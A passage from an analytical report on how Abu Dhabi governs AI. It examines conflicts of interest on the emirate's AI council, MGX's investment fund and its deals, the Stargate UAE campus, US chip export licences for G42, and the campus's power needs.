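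The obvious objection is that the same people choose the emirate's priorities and run the companies that gain from the choice. Suppose the council has to divide a budget between university research and data centres. G42 builds data centres, and its chairman and chief executive both sit on the council. Even if they are scrupulous, they know G42's needs far better than a university's, and they have good reason to think that what is good for G42 is good for Abu Dhabi.

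Board lists don't show whether council members profit personally, because they don't include shareholdings or pay. Al Mubarak's position at Mubadala doesn't entitle him to its gains, which belong to the emirate, and a seat on MGX's board doesn't by itself give a member a stake in the company. The objection doesn't depend on personal gain, however. If MGX overpaid for a stake, four of the eleven council members reviewing the emirate's strategy would be reviewing a decision of their own board.

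It is also a problem for competitors. A rival company that wanted to build data centres in Abu Dhabi would depend on priorities set by a council that includes G42's chief executive and chairman, but would have no seat on it. The company might reasonably hesitate to share its plans with the council.

There is still a serious case for the arrangement, because it is fast. The council announced MGX within seven weeks, with its partners already in place, whereas a more conventional government might spend a year consulting on an AI investment fund and another recruiting someone to run it. AI companies raise money in large rounds that close quickly, so an investor who has to wait for a ministry may miss them.

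It also suits projects that take a long time to pay off. No member has left since January 2024, and the members answer to a ruler who doesn't face elections. Members who approve a campus can expect to still be on the council when it opens, and can accept losses in the meantime that would be hard to defend to a parliament or impatient shareholders.

The best version of this defence compares the council to the board of a holding company, where the heads of subsidiaries can help set the group's strategy without controversy because they all work for the same owner. The comparison fits Mubadala well, but it fits G42 and IHC less well because they have other shareholders. The council also sets policy for these companies' competitors, which a holding company's board doesn't do.

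The defence also explains why Abu Dhabi might want the overlap, but not why it would need to avoid disclosure or recusal. A public register of members' interests would take a few days to compile and wouldn't delay any investment. Recusal would be more disruptive, but the larger council could manage it. If everyone at the October MGX meeting stepped aside from a decision about MGX, seven members would remain, and Khaled bin Mohamed could preside as vice-chairman. The same rule would have left only Khaled and Al Bannai from the original six.

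Enlarging the council has removed the best practical excuse for not having a recusal rule, whether or not that was the purpose. The federal constitution's ban on commercial activity by ministers doesn't appear to substitute for one. Unless the Arabic text of Law No. 3 contains a recusal clause, each member decides for himself when to withdraw.

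## Investments and construction: what the companies have done

### MGX's fund and its deals

MGX now invests outsiders' money as well as Abu Dhabi's. In mid-2026 it closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target, and said the fund had already invested in 14 companies, as Varghese reported in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). Dina reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026) that the commitments came from sovereign wealth funds in the region, pension funds and other large institutions. Investors in the fund don't own MGX, so their commitments don't show how Mubadala and G42 split ownership of the company.

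Money from outside investors may limit the council's influence over MGX, because a fund manager normally has to seek the best return for its investors. If the council wanted MGX to buy a stake mainly to attract a data centre to Abu Dhabi, a foreign pension fund that had invested with MGX could object that it was paying for the emirate's industrial policy. The force of that objection would depend on the MGX fund's contracts with its investors.

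A commitment is a promise to provide money when MGX asks for it, so the $49 billion doesn't measure spending. Official figures sometimes blur this. Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial centre, reported more than $100 billion of AI capital in September 2026, about half of it MGX's fund. Its announcement described the money as "deployed" in one place and "held" in another, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*

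Most of MGX's best-known deals are in funding rounds, in which a company sells new shares to several investors at once.

| Company | What it does | Size of the whole round | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develops ChatGPT | $122 billion | Co-led the round, its fifth addition to its stake |
| Anthropic | Develops the Claude models | $30 billion | Co-led the round, as an existing shareholder |
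| Anthropic | As above | $65 billion | Took part |
| xAI | Elon Musk's AI company | $20 billion | Took part |
| Databricks | Helps businesses build AI applications with their own data | $5 billion | Took part |
| Isomorphic Labs | Designs drugs with AI | $2.1 billion, then $5 billion | Took part in both |

These amounts are the totals from all investors, not MGX's share. The four rounds for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI add up to $237 billion, almost five times the size of MGX's fund, so other investors almost certainly put up most of the money.

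MGX also invests in data centres abroad. It and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX plans to build up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral.

The clearest financial result so far is from Anthropic, which listed its shares in New York in November 2026. At the 19 November closing price of $97.17 a share, MGX had gained about $20 billion on its stake, according to a company spokesperson's remarks to Bloomberg, reported by Varghese. MGX has not sold the shares, so the gain changes with their price. The gain is large compared with a $49 billion fund, but the rate of return can't be calculated without knowing what MGX paid, and some of the stake may be held outside the fund.

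### What a minority stake can influence

The $30 billion round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so all its investors together bought at most 8% of the company. The $65 billion round valued it at $965 billion, so investors in that round bought at most 7%. MGX also had an earlier stake, but its total holding is probably far too small to control the company.

Small shareholders sometimes negotiate a seat on the board, access to internal information or a veto over certain decisions. Varghese mentions no such rights in describing MGX's deals. Without them, MGX can vote its shares and talk to managers, but it can't decide what a laboratory trains, how it tests a model or when it releases one.

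Abu Dhabi has more informal influence than the percentages suggest. AI developers need to raise money repeatedly, and they will listen to an investor that has come back five times. OpenAI also needs computing power, which G42 is building for it in Abu Dhabi. If Abu Dhabi asked for early access to a new model for its government, OpenAI would have commercial reasons to agree. But Abu Dhabi is dependent too, since its plans rely heavily on American models.

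MGX could use the same influence on safety, for instance by asking for outside testing before it joins a funding round. As an investor in all three rivals, it can support common safety rules at less cost than an investor in only one. If Anthropic delayed a model to fix a safety problem and lost customers to OpenAI, MGX would recover some of its loss through its OpenAI shares.

But MGX also profits when all three grow quickly. Its directors noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI in October, and Varghese reports no discussion of safety conditions. MGX did say that one Anthropic funding round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (interpretability research studies how models arrive at their answers), but it was describing Anthropic's plans, not imposing a condition.

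### The UAE-US AI campus

The campus is a better test of coordination than MGX's purchases, because it needs a builder, customers, electricity and the agreement of two governments. The American and Emirati presidents attended its unveiling in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres on 10 square miles, with nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and agreed to tighten checks on who those providers' customers are.

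Sheikh Tahnoon spoke at the launch as chairman of Abu Dhabi's AI council, although foreign affairs are a federal power and he could have spoken as the country's National Security Adviser. The choice of title suggests that the UAE wanted to present the campus as the council's project.

A week later, G42 and its partners announced Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus (SiliconANGLE, 2025). G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. IHC is not among the named partners.

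| Link in the chain | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments agreed to the campus | Documented | US government announcement |
| G42 builds it, with American companies helping to operate it | Documented | US government and G42 announcements |
| OpenAI will use the first gigawatt | Documented | G42 announcement |
| Washington approved American chips for G42 | Documented | US government statement and rule |
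| The council reviewed progress in October 2026 | Documented | State news agency report |
| The council steers G42's decisions on the campus | Inferred | Tahnoon chairs both |
| MGX's investment helped to bring OpenAI to Abu Dhabi | Inferred | MGX has repeatedly invested in OpenAI |
| Officials want to spread the campus across the country | Reported | Unnamed people who spoke to Reuters |

The inferred links matter most for working out who decides. The council's October review shows that G42's project is on its agenda, but the members may only have listened to a presentation.

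### Chips and G42's former ties to China

American officials hesitated to let G42 have advanced chips because of its history with China. They feared that chips in Abu Dhabi, or remote access to them, would help Chinese developers. G42 had worked with Chinese businesses, notably on AI research, and by the end of 2023 Peng Xiao was explaining why it was giving up those partnerships, Fortune (2023) reported.

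In 2024, G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, according to The Next Web. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. The UAE later agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for advanced chips, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). MGX's purchase of Aligned may count towards that investment, though this is an inference.

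The first export licences did not include G42. In October 2025 Washington approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, to use in the UAE, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Smith partly confirmed the report a few weeks later, when he said that Microsoft had met "very strict conditions" to get its approvals. G42 was still negotiating, and told Semafor that it had "gold-standard" measures to keep chips from reaching China (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*).

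G42 received its own approval on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approval covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that G42 met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The market research firm TrendForce estimates that 72 of these chips draw about 140 kilowatts (reported in IT Business Net, 2026, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power*). At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 68 megawatts, about a third of the 200 megawatts in the first phase of Stargate UAE.

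The department's statement didn't specify the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising them, which would let outsiders judge how strict they are. The Next Web has since reported that G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres in February 2026. Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that by April the State Department had acknowledged G42's "already operational Regulated Technology Environment", the company's secure system for housing the chips, and tied continued access to "demonstrable security compliance".

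The current rules date from 10 July 2026. They keep the general licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE but exempt a list of approved recipients, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

- UAE government agencies are exempt, but state-owned companies are not.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 are exempt until 6 April 2027.
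- OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Apple and xAI are exempt with no expiry date, and so are their subsidiaries.

To keep their status after April, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" or apply again. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define that phrase. It could mean, for example, moving the headquarters or selling a majority of the shares. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web summarised in September.

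In early December 2026, G42 could import advanced chips without a licence, but this exemption had only four months left. If it lapsed, the campus wouldn't necessarily stop. The rule requires the final recipient and every end user to be on the list, so Oracle could still import chips for OpenAI to use. G42 would need new approval to receive more chips for itself. That would be a serious setback, because G42 wants to sell its own AI services as well as build facilities for American companies.

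A sale would also change how Abu Dhabi directs AI. American majority owners could replace Tahnoon and Peng Xiao at the company and might not want its chief executive helping set a foreign government's investment policy.

### The stablecoin payment

MGX isn't on the list of exempt companies, but the July rule includes a promise to "favorably review" licence applications involving it. The promise was controversial because MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, with a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar) linked to President Trump's family. MGX used USD1, which is issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

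The issuer of a stablecoin typically invests the dollars that back it and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as people held the tokens. MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars, so its choice of USD1 probably benefited a business connected to the president whose government was deciding on its chips.

That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the payment influenced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, gave other reasons in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), including the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its support during the war with Iran and its pledge to match its AI investments at home with investments in America. The payment also isn't evidence about who owns World Liberty, since using a company's tokens doesn't make the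 user a shareholder.

Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee have compiled a timeline of American decisions that favoured the UAE, including the May 2025 decision to drop a Biden-era rule that would have capped the country's chip imports. The timeline can help investigators decide where to look, but they would need internal messages or testimony to learn why officials acted.

### War damage and the revised plan

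The war with Iran began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. These commercial data centres were not part of the campus, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

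Reuters spoke to six unnamed people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres spread across the UAE. Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Reuters couldn't establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

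G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. This is compatible with the sources' account, since two of them said the first phase would go ahead on the original site with some extra protection. The Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah, also citing unnamed people, reported in September that construction had continued through the war after the companies took steps to protect workers. Al Olama's on-the-record remarks at Dreamforce that month about changing the requirements for data centres give some support to the Reuters account.

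Spreading the campus out would make it harder for one missile attack to disable it, but would also complicate the politics, because a project that Abu Dhabi has so far led largely on its own territory would become a national one. The UAE's mountains are mostly in the north and north-east, in emirates such as Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Abu Dhabi's laws don't apply there, so to add a site in Fujairah, the council would need that emirate's ruler to agree, and probably more help from federal ministries.

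### Power and the first 200 megawatts

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are due in 2026, but by early December no one had publicly confirmed that they were running. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that the first phase would open before the end of the year, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the date in late October.

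The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images and company statements. On 23 November its page on the project, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, listed current power as zero and the status as "under construction". The page's entry for 1 December, which describes the first two buildings as operational, is a projection. Epoch AI estimated the opening date by comparing the buildings with a similar data centre in Ajman. Its latest image dates from November 2025, when the two buildings were partly complete, so neither the zero power figure nor the December entry shows the current state of the site.

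Even if the first phase opens on time, it will be only 4% of the planned campus. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE will be running in January 2028, at a cost of about $38 billion. Epoch AI based that estimate on images taken before the war, so it doesn't account for blast-resistant concrete or a change of sites.

Electricity is unlikely to delay the first phase but could easily limit later ones. IT Business Net calculates that 200 megawatts of chips running all year would use about 2.1 terawatt-hours, or 1.2% of the UAE's 2025 demand, including an extra 18% for cooling and other overheads. All of Stargate UAE would use 10.3 terawatt-hours, about 6% of national demand, and the 5-gigawatt campus would use 51.7, or 30%. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts the full campus at a quarter of current demand, roughly matching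 IT Business Net's figure without the overheads.

These figures assume that the chips run at full power all the time, which they won't. At half power, Stargate UAE would need about 5.2 terawatt-hours a year. (IT Business Net mistakenly says that this is more than 6.) The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that all the data centres in the UAE will use just over 6 terawatt-hours in 2030, and Abu Dhabi's power procurement company has used a similar figure in its planning. Stargate at half power would use most of that. The remaining 4 gigawatts of the campus would need power stations and grid connections well beyond what the forecast covers, and if the sites move to other emirates, some of this infrastructure will have to be built there.
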